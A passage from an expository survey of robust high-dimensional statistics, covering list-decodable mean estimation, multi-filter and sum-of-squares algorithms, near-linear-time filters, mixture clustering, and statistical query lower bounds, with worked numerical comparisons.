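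At 10,000 dimensions, d is ten thousand points and d³ is a trillion. The comparison is not quite even, because the d³ figure includes the points needed to estimate an unknown covariance, and Diakonikolas and colleagues later reduced it to d². Their adversary can also replace genuine points, whereas the adversary in the November paper can only add points after seeing the genuine ones. Charikar and colleagues calculated that the stronger adversary would worsen their bound by a factor of at most 1/√α, which is 1.15 here. The theorem of Lai and colleagues holds only when the corrupted fraction is below some unspecified constant, and the comparison assumes that a quarter is small enough.

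The November algorithm is weak when little of the data is corrupted, as the last column shows. With 1% corrupted, its error bound is still of order σ, although an error of order 0.1σ is possible under bounded variance. Charikar and colleagues left open whether a single algorithm could both handle a minority of good data and have an error that vanishes as α approaches 1.

### Mixtures and communities in networks

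For any one component of a mixture of distributions, the points from the other components can be treated as bad data, even when they are most of the data set. The list guarantee applies to each component, so a single list contains, for each one, an estimate close to its mean. Suppose the smallest component has a share α of the data and every component has variance at most σ² in every direction. The algorithm can then separate the components if their means are further apart than order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. With k components of similar size, this separation is of order σ√k, which matches the best efficient clustering methods at the time, and those assumed little or no corruption. A component may be split between several entries in the list, which is hard to avoid because an adversary could place a fake cluster right next to a real one.

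The same reduction finds communities in a network of n nodes. In the planted partition model, each member of a community links to each other member with probability a/n and to anyone else with probability b/n. An adversary controls some nodes and chooses their outgoing links. Each node's row of links is a data point in n dimensions, and rows from the same community have the same mean. The learner estimates these means and assigns a node to a community if the node's coordinate in that community's estimated mean is above (a + b)/(2n).

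With k communities of equal size and b = a/2, this recovers most of each community when a is well above k³·log k. The best efficient methods for networks without an adversary needed a to be about k². For ten communities, these thresholds are about 2,300 and 100, ignoring constants. The matrix result avoids a logarithmic factor that a few nodes with unusually many links would otherwise add to the variance in sparse networks.

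### A few verified answers

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies how small α, the share of reliable sources, can be when each source provides several pieces of data. Each item has a true yes-or-no value, and each reviewer rates q random items. Unreliable reviewers may give any answers. If the reliable reviewers make no mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the values whenever α is above 1/2^q. With ten items per reviewer, one reliable reviewer in about a thousand is enough. At α = 1/2^q, the unreliable reviewers can make every pattern of answers equally common, so the data contains no information about the true values.

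For each set of q items, the method counts how often reviewers gave each of the 2^q possible patterns of answers. The true pattern has a share above 1/2^q, so the method can rule out every pattern at or below that share, and there is always at least one. Ruling out one pattern for every set of q items leaves only a limited number of substantially different assignments for all n items. The method then uses verified values for a random selection of items to identify the right assignment, and the number of verified values needed does not depend on n.

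The method is meant to extract one group's preferences from a survey that did not record who belonged to the group. A company could ask a few students about some of its products, then use an old survey of all its customers to infer what students think of the rest. But the algorithm needs about n^q reviewers for n items, which is a trillion when n = 1,000 and q = 4. The fast version also needs about 4^q/η verified values, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get all but a share η of the items right. For q = 4 and η = 0.1, that is about 2,600 values for only 1,000 items. A slower version needs far fewer verified values.

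### Where the guarantees run out

The general theorem gives no useful bound for linear classification. Suppose the genuine points are standard Gaussian and a flat boundary through the origin determines their labels. With the logistic loss, S and r are both constants, so the bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√α, which is at least 1. But the parameter w = 0, which ignores the data, has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Since the loss is never negative, the excess loss of w = 0 is at most 0.69, and any bound above that is uninformative. Mean estimation avoids this problem because the learner can shrink the radius repeatedly, which relies on strong convexity, a property the logistic loss lacks.

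The algorithm is also slow. In the running example, the semidefinite program has ten billion unknowns for the parameters alone, and the algorithm may have to solve it again each time it adjusts the weights. In each round, the clustering stage repeats the whole procedure on every cluster of several hundred random partitions. The running time is polynomial, but Charikar and colleagues report no experiments. The learner must also supply r, S and α, though an underestimate of α still works.

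Part of the error is unavoidable. Charikar and colleagues showed that the bound cannot depend on the data's spread in a typical direction instead of S, which reflects only the widest direction. In their example, all the data comes from one Gaussian, but a smaller Gaussian with a different mean can account for a share α of the points. At α = 0.1, the smaller Gaussian's mean can be about 1.3 standard deviations from the centre, in any direction.

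If the large Gaussian has k directions with standard deviation at least s, there are exponentially many possible hidden means far from one another. Any list of 2^(k−1) candidates misses the true one by at least 0.3s with probability at least one half. In the running example k is 10,000, so no list of practical length can do better than 0.3. A few verified points can't either, because the reduction between the two models implies that beating this error takes at least about 3,000 of them. The lower bound on the error grows only as √log(1/α) as α shrinks, whereas the algorithm's error grows as 1/√α up to a logarithmic factor. The paper left open which is closer to the best achievable error.

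## How did later work improve the list?

The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues returned about 1/α candidates, one of them within order σ/√α of the true mean up to a logarithmic factor. It was slow, and nobody knew whether a smaller error was possible. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) answered that question for two kinds of data. If the genuine data is known only to have variance at most σ² in every direction, no list whose length depends on α alone can guarantee an error below order σ/√α. If the genuine data is Gaussian with known variance σ² in every direction, an error of order σ√log(1/α) is possible, and no list of length polynomial in 1/α can guarantee a smaller order. Ignoring constants, these errors are about 32σ and 2.6σ at α = 0.001.

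A much smaller error therefore requires stronger assumptions about the genuine data, or a longer list. Under bounded variance, the main thing left to improve was the speed of the algorithms. In this section σ is 1.

### Splitting the data as well as trimming it

A filter can rely on distance from the median to identify bad points only when most of the data is good. When α = 0.1, the data projected onto a direction v may form ten clusters, and the points far from the median may be the good ones.

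The multi-filter, which Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart introduced, trims the data when it can. Otherwise it splits the data into two overlapping subsets and continues with each. It guarantees only that at least one of the subsets is cleaner than the original. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020), in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, gave a version that needs only bounded variance. It projects the data onto the direction of largest variance and does the following:

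1. Find the interval I that leaves a share α/8 of the data beyond each end. At most an eighth of the genuine points can lie beyond either end, so μ's projection is inside I or close to it.
2. Double the width of I. If the points inside the wider interval have variance of at most order log²(1/α), do not split. If the whole data set also has low variance, accept this direction. If not, reduce each point's weight in proportion to its squared distance from I.
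3. Otherwise, choose a cut t and a margin R. One subset keeps every point above t − R, and the other keeps every point below t + R.

The overlap keeps most genuine points in the correct subset. Suppose μ's projection is above t. A genuine point is missing from the upper subset only if its projection is more than R below μ's, and by Chebyshev's inequality this happens to at most 1/R² of them. The algorithm chooses t and R so that each subset drops at least a 48·log₂(2/α)/R² share of the data. At α = 0.1, the share of all data that the correct subset drops is therefore at least 207 times the share of genuine points it drops.

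This ratio also limits how many genuine points are lost through repeated splitting. The correct subset can't become smaller than the number of genuine points in it, so its size can fall by a factor of at most about 2/α. Over all its splits, it loses at most about 1.4% of the genuine points.

To limit the number of subsets, the algorithm requires the squares of the two new sizes to add up to at most the square of the old size. Two subsets that each hold 70% of the old subset and share 40% of it satisfy this, because 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. The algorithm keeps a subset only if it has at least αn/2 points, so there are never more than 4/α² subsets. It returns one candidate mean per subset, and a simple clean-up step reduces the list to order 1/α candidates. One of the candidates is within order log(1/α)/√α of μ.

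### Higher-degree polynomials

Even for Gaussian data, an algorithm that looks only at variances can't get below an error of order 1/√α. Suppose the genuine tenth of the data is standard Gaussian along v, and the adversary gives every outlier the same coordinate along v, √10 away from μ. The variance of all the data along v is then exactly 1, as it would be for clean data, but the average is 2.85 away from μ. The average fourth power of the deviation from that average is 11.7, compared with 3 for clean Gaussian data, so checking it would detect the corruption.

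If a fraction α of the points lies at distance D from the rest, those points add about αD^(2ℓ) to the average 2ℓth power of the deviation. They stand out once D is well above α^(−1/(2ℓ)), a threshold that shrinks as ℓ grows.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart therefore search over all polynomials of degree up to ℓ in the coordinates, with projections as the degree-one case. The search is still an eigenvalue calculation, but on a matrix with about d^ℓ rows. If some polynomial varies much more over the data than it would over a standard Gaussian centred at the data's average, the algorithm trims or splits the data according to the polynomial's values.

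A polynomial's variance over the genuine data can depend on the unknown mean μ. A projection has variance 1 wherever μ is, but the square of a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1 has variance 2 + 4m². A large variance may therefore mean only that μ is far from the data's average. To check for this, the algorithm rewrites the polynomials that determine the variance as functions of several separate points, each entering linearly, and fills in those points one at a time with random data points. If the result is abnormally large, some step must have caused a jump, and the algorithm can use that step to find a projection along which the data is too spread out. It then trims or splits along that projection instead of the polynomial.

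The degree ℓ sets the trade-off. The error is of order α^(−1/(2ℓ)) up to logarithmic factors, and the running time is (dℓ/α)^O(ℓ).

| Degree ℓ | Error, up to logarithmic factors | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α^(−1/2) | polynomial |
| 1/(2c), for a constant c | α^(−c) | polynomial, with an exponent of order 1/c |
| order log(1/α) | log^(3/2)(1/α) | (d/α)^O(log(1/α)) |

Raising ℓ improves the proven bound only when α is very small, because for fixed ℓ the bound includes a factor √ℓ·(ℓ + log(1/α))·log²(2 + log(1/α)), which grows with ℓ. At α = 0.1, the whole bound, without its constant, is about 22 for ℓ = 1 and 23 for ℓ = 2. At α = 0.001, it is about 1,200 for ℓ = 1 and 340 for ℓ = 2. The theorem also requires a number of points that grows as d^(4ℓ), which is 10³² for ℓ = 2 in 10,000 dimensions.

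The error in the last row of the table is still above the best possible error of √log(1/α). A 2022 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane, Karmalkar, Pensia and Pittas achieves the best possible error, using d^O(log(1/α)) points. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* uses this algorithm as a first step.

### Sum-of-squares proofs

At about the same time, Pravesh Kothari, Jacob Steinhardt and David Steurer, and separately Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li, found another way to use higher moments. Their methods rely on sum-of-squares proofs, which show that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². A proof may also use any constraints on the variables. Many true inequalities have no short proof of this kind, but when a proof uses only low-degree polynomials, a semidefinite program can find it.

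Higher moments, unlike the variance, are hard to check directly. The fourth moment along a direction v is a polynomial of degree four in v, and maximising such polynomials over all directions is NP-hard in general. But for well-behaved data, the bound on the fourth moment has a sum-of-squares proof. For a standard Gaussian, the fourth moment along v is 3(v₁² + … + v_d²)², which equals 3 for every unit vector, and a large enough sample comes close to this. Such a proof certifies that the moment is small in every direction, and it can replace the variance test.

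The estimator looks for a set of points of the right size whose 2ℓth moment has a certified bound of this kind. When the corrupted fraction ε is small, this set shares nearly all its points with the clean sample, so by the overlap argument for resilient sets, their means differ by at most order ε^(1−1/(2ℓ)). Ignoring constants, this is 0.018 for ε = 0.01 and ℓ = 4, compared with 0.1 when only the variance is bounded. Unlike a variance test, the method can do better than √ε without knowing the covariance.

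Searching through the sets would take exponential time. The semidefinite program instead produces a table of numbers that behave like averages over all the valid sets. The table has one number for how often each point belongs to the set, one for how often each pair of points does, and so on up to some degree. These numbers must satisfy every inequality that has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof. The argument in the last paragraph has such a proof, so the mean computed from the table has the same error bound.

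When the good fraction α is small, the overlap argument works with a smaller overlap. Suppose the points shared by a candidate set and the genuine set make up a fraction α/2 of each. Then the mean of the shared points is at most order α^(−1/(2ℓ)) from the mean of either set. For Gaussian data at α = 0.001, this distance is at most about 45 for ℓ = 1, 8.8 for ℓ = 2 and 4.6 for ℓ = 4.

With ten identical clusters there are ten valid sets, and the table may average over them. Every point then has an average membership of 0.1, which doesn't show which cluster it belongs to. But the entry for a pair of points is 0.1 if they are in the same cluster and 0 if they are not, so these entries identify the clusters. The program also has to favour tables that spread membership evenly over the points, because otherwise its solution could describe only one false cluster.

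*List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau, 2020) describes the multi-filter and the sum-of-squares method as reaching errors of the form α^(−c/ℓ), with different constants c, in time (d/α)^O(ℓ). The sum-of-squares method covers more distributions. It works for any that satisfies a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a slowly changing function of the data can vary, whereas the higher-degree multi-filter was designed for Gaussians with known covariance. But the sum-of-squares method can be very slow. *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (Raghavendra and Yau, 2019) gives a mean estimator whose running time is d raised to a power of order 1/α⁴ or ℓ, whichever is larger, and 1/α⁴ is 10,000 when α = 0.1.

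### Guessing in a small subspace

Under bounded variance, a much simpler method reaches the best possible error, which is of order 1/√α. It uses the fact that random data points are good guesses for μ in low dimensions. If α = 0.1, a list of 50 random data points contains at least one genuine point with probability 99.5%. A genuine point is typically about √d from μ, so if d is about 1/α, at least one point on the list is probably within order 1/√α of μ.

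In high dimensions, the algorithm only needs to find a subspace of about 1/α dimensions that contains most of the difference between μ and the average of the data. It then guesses the part of μ inside the subspace and uses the average for the rest, where it is a good estimate.

The University of Washington's *Efficient algorithms for list-decodable mean estimation* (2025) explains why the top eigenvectors span such a subspace. If μ lies at distance D from the average of the data along some direction, the genuine points, which make up a share α of the data, contribute at least αD² to the variance in that direction. So D is at most √(C/α) in any direction where the variance is at most C.

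Suppose the running example has at most 100 directions with variance above 11. Outside the subspace they span, the average is at most √110 ≈ 10.5 from μ. Inside it, a typical genuine point is about 10 from μ. The combined error is about 15, compared with 100 for a random genuine point in the full space.

If more than order 1/α directions have large variance, outliers must be responsible, because 1/α separate clusters can produce at most about 1/α such directions, one for each cluster's mean. The algorithm then has to filter, but the usual guarantee of removing more outliers than inliers is too weak. In a data set of a million points with 100,000 inliers, a filter that removed two outliers for every inlier could remove all the inliers within its first 300,000 removals.

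The filter therefore scores each point by its squared length in the top k = 10/α directions combined. Suppose α = 0.1, so k = 100, and the variance in each of these directions is C = 11. The average score over all the data is Ck = 1,100. The average over the genuine points is at most k + C/α = 210, where k comes from their spread and C/α from the position of their mean. The filter removes points with probability proportional to their scores, so it removes a much smaller share of the genuine points than of all points. The proof requires the first share to be at most half the second. At that ratio, if the filter removes 100,000 points, at most 5,000 of them are genuine, and the genuine fraction of the data rises from 10% to 10.6%.

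Repeating this step keeps the data in a state called saturation:

share of genuine points kept ≥ √(share of all points kept).

For example, when a quarter of the data is left, at least half of the genuine points remain, and they make up at least 20% of the remaining data. Saturation also guarantees that the filter stops, since a saturated set has at least α²n points.

The filter loses some genuine points, and the variance of those that remain may increase. If a share β of the data is left, genuine points make up at least α/√β of it, and their variance is at most 1/√β. The achievable error is of order √(variance / genuine fraction), so the factors of 1/√β cancel, leaving 1/√α.

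In real data the top k directions have different variances. One very distant cluster, possibly the genuine one, could dominate the scores. To prevent this, the algorithm rescales the data to have equal variance in all k directions before it computes the scores.

### Near-linear time

This filter, called SIFT, comes from *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (Diakonikolas, Kane, Kongsgaard and colleagues, 2020). Its full analysis takes about five pages. Each round needs only the top k eigenvectors, but on some inputs every round removes just one point, so the filter may need as many rounds as there are points.

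The paper's faster version uses matrix multiplicative weights to build its scores from the covariance matrices of earlier rounds as well as the current one. The scores then cover many more directions, and each round can reach many outliers at once. After about log d rounds, the sum of the k largest eigenvalues has halved. If some of the top directions have much more variance than the rest, the algorithm adds the top k directions to the subspace and continues in the directions that remain. It can do this only a logarithmic number of times, so the final subspace has about k·log d dimensions. The slow filter then runs inside this subspace on a smaller sample.

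Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had reached near-linear time in n and d a few months earlier, also using low-dimensional guessing. Their algorithm starts from a trial centre ν and finds the weighting of the data, with no weight above 1/(αn), that has the least spread around ν, measured by the sum of the 1/α largest eigenvalues. If ν is far from μ, this spread is often close to the squared distance between them. The algorithm then projects the data onto the top directions and tries random points as new centres until one of them halves the spread. When the spread is not close to the squared distance, at most a share α/2 of the half of the weight nearest to ν in those directions is on genuine points, so the algorithm can safely discard that half. It outputs a centre, removes the weight around it and starts again, about 1/α times.

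The table compares the running times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses a million points, 10,000 dimensions and α = 0.1.

| Algorithm | Error | Running time | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-filter for bounded variance (2020) | log(1/α)/√α | n²d/α² | 10¹⁸ |
| SIFT, basic version (2020) | 1/√α | n²d/α | 10¹⁷ |
| Descent from a trial centre (2020) | 1/√α | nd/α⁶ or more | 10¹⁶ |
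| SIFT, fast version (2020) | 1/√α | nd/α + 1/α⁶ | 10¹¹ |

The SIFT paper suggests that its sharper analysis would also cut the descent algorithm's time to about nd/α⁴. A variant of fast SIFT drops the 1/α⁶ term but increases the error by a factor of √log(1/α).

*Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gave an algorithm that runs in time of order n^(1+c)·d for any fixed c > 0. This was below nd/α, which had seemed a natural barrier because computing the top 1/α eigenvectors once takes that long. So did the fastest known method for clustering a clean mixture of 1/α components, which was then almost twenty years old. With c = 0.1, the example would take about 4 × 10¹⁰ steps. The paper also shows how to cluster well-separated mixtures in almost-linear time, with nearly the same separation as earlier spectral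 methods.

### How far apart must clusters be?

The 2016 list could already separate the components of a mixture, because it contains an estimate of each component's mean and each point can be assigned to the nearest candidate. With smaller errors in the list, this works for means that are closer together. Consider k equally large Gaussian components with variance 1 in every direction. In 2002, Santosh Vempala and Grant Wang showed how to cluster them when their means are about k^(1/4) apart. Their method projects the data onto the top k eigenvectors. After projection, the squared distance between two points from the same component averages 2k and varies by order √k. If the points come from components whose means are Δ apart, the average is 2k + Δ². Comparing pairs of points therefore works only if Δ² is well above √k.

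The 2017 multi-filter went below k^(1/4), and so did the sum-of-squares algorithms. The table leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Method | Separation | At k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| List from the 2016 semidefinite program | √k | 100 |
| Vempala and Wang's comparison of pairs | k^(1/4) | 10 |
| Multi-filter of constant degree | k^c for any constant c > 0 | 3.2 for c = 1/8 |
| Multi-filter of degree log k | log^(3/2) k | 28 |
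| Least possible with a polynomial number of points | √log k | 3 |

The running time of the constant-degree multi-filter includes a factor of (k/c)^(1/c), up to a constant in the exponent. The version of degree log k takes time of order k^(log k). The separation it requires is smaller than k^(1/4) only when there are more than about 25 million components.

The multi-filter also handles components with different, unknown variances. In 10,000 dimensions, two points from a Gaussian with standard deviation s are about 141s apart, and few points from other components are much closer. Dividing the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour by 141 therefore gives a rough estimate of s for that point's component. The algorithm runs the list method once for each plausible value of s. It still works if a small share of the data is corrupted, and that share doesn't depend on the dimension.

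If the components have bounded variance but need not be Gaussian, the separation remains of order √k, up to logarithmic factors in some versions. Later work on this case has made clustering faster but has reduced the separation by at most logarithmic factors.

### A longer list with a smaller error

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, from November 2025, asks what a longer list can achieve when the genuine data is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. For any accuracy η up to order √log(1/α), a list of length

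L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/η²))

can contain a point within η of μ. The length doesn't depend on the dimension, and no method can do better than a constant factor in the exponent.

The proof assumes unlimited data. Call a point a possible mean if the density of the data is everywhere at least α times the density of a standard Gaussian centred on that point. Build a list by adding possible means one at a time, each more than η from all the earlier ones. The proof bounds the length of this list:

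1. Give each entry a cell made up of the points closer to it than to any other entry. Let qᵢ be the share of entry i's Gaussian that falls inside its own cell. The data must put at least αqᵢ of its mass in that cell, and the total mass is 1, so the qᵢ add up to at most 1/α.
2. If the entries are 10√log(1/α) apart, every qᵢ is at least one half, so there can be at most 2/α of them. This is essentially the argument from 2017.
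3. If the entries are closer together, compare qᵢ with pᵢ, the probability that entry i has the largest inner product with a random Gaussian vector. The pᵢ add up to 1. Shift cell i so that its entry is at the origin. The cell then contains every vector for which entry i wins this contest, and also everything within η/2 of such a vector. Widening a region in Gaussian space raises its probability by at least a known factor, and this gives qᵢ ≥ pᵢ·exp(cη√log(1/pᵢ)) for η up to 1, where c is a constant.
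4. If every pᵢ equals 1/L, the qᵢ add up to at least exp(cη√log L). Since this is at most 1/α, log L is at most log²(1/α)/(c²η²).

The pᵢ need not be equal, and the argument would fail if they could fall off as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The paper rules this out by showing that the largest inner product among L well-separated entries could not grow on average as √log L, as it does, if the same few entries had the largest inner product nearly every time.

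This does not contradict the lower bound of Charikar and colleagues, in which even an exponentially long list misses the true mean. Their hidden group can be narrower than the rest of the data, so it could be in many different places. When the hidden group is known to have variance 1 in every direction, its tail extends beyond the tail of a standard Gaussian centred elsewhere. To make each false mean plausible, the adversary has to add points in that tail, and it has only a limited number of points.

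The algorithm starts with a short list whose error is of order √log(1/α) and refines each entry separately. A filter based on high-degree polynomials finds a subspace that nearly contains μ and whose dimension doesn't depend on d. The algorithm then searches a fine grid in that subspace. It keeps a grid point if it can choose weights for the data, adding up to αn, so that the moments around that point match a standard Gaussian's. It drops any point too close to one it has already kept.

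The running time is polynomial in d for fixed α and η, but the bounds are very large. If the constant in the exponent is 1, the list at α = 0.1 has about 200 entries for η = 1, about 1.6 billion for η = 0.5 and about 10²³⁰ for η = 0.1. The running time is d^O(log L) plus a term that grows at least exponentially in L. The subspace's dimension is bounded by k^O(k) with k = 100·log²(1/α)/η², and this bound is far more than 10,000 even for η = 1.

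The result matters most for semi-verified learning, where a few trusted points are used to select an entry from the list. With the older short lists, adding trusted points could not push the error below the list's error unless there were enough of them to estimate the mean directly. With the longer list, order log(L)/η² trusted points are enough for an error of η, regardless of d. At α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, that is about 85 points, ignoring constants. Estimating the mean from trusted points alone would take d/η², or 40,000 in 10,000 dimensions.

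## What must a fast algorithm give up?

A fast algorithm gives up no accuracy when we know only that the inliers' variance is bounded, or when we know that they are sub-Gaussian with a given covariance. In both cases, the filter's error is of the lowest possible order. If we know that the inliers are exactly Gaussian, the Tukey median has an error of order εσ but takes exponential time, while the filter's error bound is still εσ√log(1/ε).

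The table shows the errors at σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, without constant factors or sampling error.

| Inliers | What the adversary may do | Least possible error | Error of fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | replace points | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | replace points | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Gaussian, known covariance | replace points | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Gaussian, known covariance | only add points | 0.010 | 0.010 |

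The gap in the third row is small, a factor of 2.1 at 1% corruption and 3.7 at one part in a million, and it shows up only in very large samples. In 10,000 dimensions, reducing the sampling error to 0.01 takes 100 million points. But no known polynomial-time algorithm closes the gap, and *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that none can.

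### Algorithms that only ask for averages

Researchers usually prove that a statistical problem is hard for a broad class of algorithms rather than for every fast algorithm. Here the class is statistical query algorithms, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. Such an algorithm submits a function f with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of f over the distribution, accurate to within a tolerance τ that it chooses in advance. It has no access to individual data points.

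Anyone with real data can answer such a query by averaging f over about 1/τ² points. A lower bound in this model shows that an algorithm needs either very many queries or a very small tolerance, which roughly means either a very long running time or a very large sample.

Most methods in this field fit the statistical query model. Each entry of a covariance matrix is the average of a product of two coordinates, and the share of data beyond a cutoff is the average of a function that is 1 beyond the cutoff and 0 elsewhere. The 2016 filter therefore has a statistical query version. The model excludes some algorithms, and the standard example is Gaussian elimination, which quickly learns parity functions from clean data. No efficient statistical query algorithm can learn them.

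### Hiding one direction among many

The lower bound uses a distribution that is hard to distinguish from a standard Gaussian. The data follows a one-dimensional distribution A along a secret direction v and is standard Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. Anyone who knew v could see A immediately by projecting the data onto v.

Guessing directions at random doesn't work. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction has an inner product of about 0.01 with v, so only about a ten-thousandth of the variance along that direction comes from the data's component along v.

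Moments reveal v only if A's moments differ from those of a standard Gaussian. For example, if A had a variance other than 1, the covariance matrix would reveal v. But if A has the same first m moments as a standard Gaussian, then so does the data in every direction. The lowest-degree moments that can reveal v are those of degree m + 1, and there are about d^(m+1) of them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this into a proof for all statistical queries:

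1. Take two possible secret directions v and v′ with inner product t. Seen along v, the data that hides v′ is a blend of A, scaled by t, and Gaussian noise, scaled by √(1 − t²).
2. Blending shrinks any departure from the Gaussian in the jth moment by a factor t^j. The first m moments have no departure, so what remains is of order t^(m+1).
3. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions whose inner products are all close to 1/√d. The corresponding distributions are almost uncorrelated with one another, so each query rules out only a tiny share of them.
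4. An algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance so small that answering one query takes about d^((m+1)/2) points.

With d = 10,000 and m = 3, that is 100 million points.

This applies to robust mean estimation if the adversary can corrupt a Gaussian whose mean is shifted from zero along v until its moments match those of a Gaussian centred at zero. Any estimator accurate enough to tell the two means apart would then have to find v.

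An adversary who can replace points can easily match the first two moments of a Gaussian with a shifted mean. For example, it can delete the rightmost 1% of a standard Gaussian sample and put the same number of points 2.7 to the left of the centre. The variance is still about 1, but the mean has moved 0.054 to the left. The third moment reveals this attack because the data is now skewed to the left. A more careful adversary can also match the third moment, and then the fourth.

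The construction in the paper matches moments using a polynomial. It starts from a Gaussian whose mean is 100 times the corrupted fraction ε and adds a small polynomial to the density over the central region, which removes probability in some places and adds it in others. The number of moments it can match grows as log^(1/4)(1/ε). Because of the factor of 100, the barrier doesn't depend on the constant in front of ε.

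By the theorem, a statistical query algorithm with error of order ε has complexity at least d raised to a power of order log(1/ε)^(1/4). More generally, for any c between 0 and 1/2, error of order ε·log(1/ε)^(1/2 − c) requires complexity at least d raised to a power of order log(1/ε)^(c/2). Reducing the filter's error by any fixed power of log(1/ε) therefore takes super-polynomial time in this model.

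The same paper gives an algorithm that achieves error of order ε in time d^O(√log(1/ε)). It runs the filter first, then compares higher moments up to degree √log(1/ε) with those of a Gaussian and removes the points responsible for any large difference. In any direction where those moments match, the mean is off by at most order ε. Only a few directions fail to match, and the algorithm searches those exhaustively.

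"Super-polynomial" here describes how the running time grows as ε shrinks. For a fixed ε, the running time is a fixed, modest power of d. Leaving out constants, the exponents in the lower and upper bounds are 1.5 and 2.1 at ε = 0.01, and 1.9 and 3.7 at ε = 0.000001. The theorem doesn't rule out a usable algorithm at the corruption levels found in practice.

Hidden-direction problems are also hard for other families of algorithms. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) shows this for the semidefinite programs behind the sum-of-squares method, and *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) shows it for tests that compare a polynomial of the data with a threshold. In September 2025 Kamath still described the extra √log(1/ε) as probably unavoidable for efficient estimators. Work from 2026 extends the hidden-direction argument to new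 problems, and the gap in the table remains.

### Why adding points is easier to handle than replacing them

The lower bound does not apply when the adversary can only add points. In that case, a fast algorithm reaches an error of order ε.

The variance is much more informative when the adversary only adds outliers. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the adversary wants to keep the variance at exactly 1. The inliers make up 99% of the data and contribute 0.99, so the outliers can contribute only 0.01. This puts them about one standard deviation from the mean, where they move the average by 0.01. The adversary who replaced points moved it by 0.054 with the same variance, because deleting a tail lowered the variance and so allowed more distant outliers.

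However, the ordinary filter can't enforce a variance of exactly 1. About 1% of the inliers lie more than 2.3 standard deviations from the mean on a given side. If the outliers are there too, the filter would have to delete about one inlier for every outlier. The outliers can therefore stay in the data, where they move the average by 0.023.

In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas and colleagues got past this by looking at many directions at once. An inlier may well be 2.6 standard deviations from the mean in one direction, but it is very unlikely to be that far out in ten perpendicular directions at once. Across those ten directions, an inlier's squared distance from the mean averages 10. An outlier 2.6 standard deviations out in all ten has a squared distance of about 68, which only about one inlier in eight billion would reach. Outliers that raise the variance in many directions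 therefore become easy to remove.

After this filtering, the average is accurate to order ε in all but about log(1/ε) directions. In the remaining directions, the algorithm takes medians along a dense set of lines and combines them. The number of lines is exponential in the number of these directions, so it is only polynomial in 1/ε.

The final error can come close to 1.77εσ, while the lower bound for this adversary is 1.25εσ. The factor of √2 between them comes from covering a convex body with a ball. Each median confines μ to a slab, so together the medians confine it to a convex body, and the best general guarantee is that a body of diameter D fits in a ball of radius D/√2.

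### When most of the data is bad

The gap is wider for list-decodable estimation. At α = 0.01, a list of reasonable length can contain a point within order √log(1/α) = 2.1 standard deviations of the mean of Gaussian data. Methods that use only the variance reach an error of order 1/√α = 10 standard deviations.

The hidden-direction argument explains the difference. As long as the genuine points lie within about α^(−1/ℓ) of the rest along v, the adversary can arrange the other points so that all moments up to degree ℓ match a Gaussian's. At α = 0.01, this limit is 10 for ℓ = 2, 3.2 for ℓ = 4 and 2.2 for ℓ = 6.

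Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for lists in 2017. A statistical query algorithm that returns a list of less than exponential length with error of order α^(−1/ℓ) needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−Ω(ℓ)). That tolerance corresponds to using d^(Ω(ℓ)) points. The higher-degree multi-filter has requirements of the same form, so algorithms in this class can improve on it by at most a constant factor in the exponent.

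### Unknown covariance

An estimator that doesn't know the inliers' covariance has no fixed standard for judging the data's variance. Suppose the inliers have a variance of only 0.1 along a secret direction v. The adversary adds 10% outliers in two equal groups, centred about 2.8 on either side of μ and each with variance 1. The total variance along v is then 1, so the covariance matrix matches that of a standard Gaussian, and the third moment is zero by symmetry.

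This matches three moments, so a fast algorithm needs nearly d² points (100 million when d = 10,000) just to estimate the variance in every direction to within a factor of two, while exponential-time methods need only about d. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this lower bound holds even if the adversary only adds points. There is a similar gap in estimating sparse means. If only k of μ's coordinates are nonzero, about k·log d points are enough in principle, but fast algorithms need nearly k². With k = 50 and d = 10,000, that is about 460 points versus 2,500.

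The earlier barrier also limits how accurately a fast algorithm can estimate the covariance. Against an adversary who replaces points, no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can get the error below order ε·log(1/ε) in the direction where the error is largest. Ignoring constants, that is 0.046 at ε = 0.01, while 0.01 is possible in principle.

When the adversary only adds points, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* achieves error of order ε for the covariance too, but its running time includes a factor of (1/ε) raised to a power of order log⁴(1/ε). That power is about 450 at ε = 0.01, before constants. The algorithm is slow because it has to check averages of quadratic functions of the data. The values of such a function are skewed, so their median differs from their mean, and the algorithm has no known higher moments to use instead. Diakonikolas and colleagues left open the problem of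 making the running time polynomial in 1/ε, which they thought would take fundamentally new ideas.

### How close to one half

An estimator can in principle tolerate any corrupted fraction below one half, but the early theorems for fast algorithms covered only small ε.

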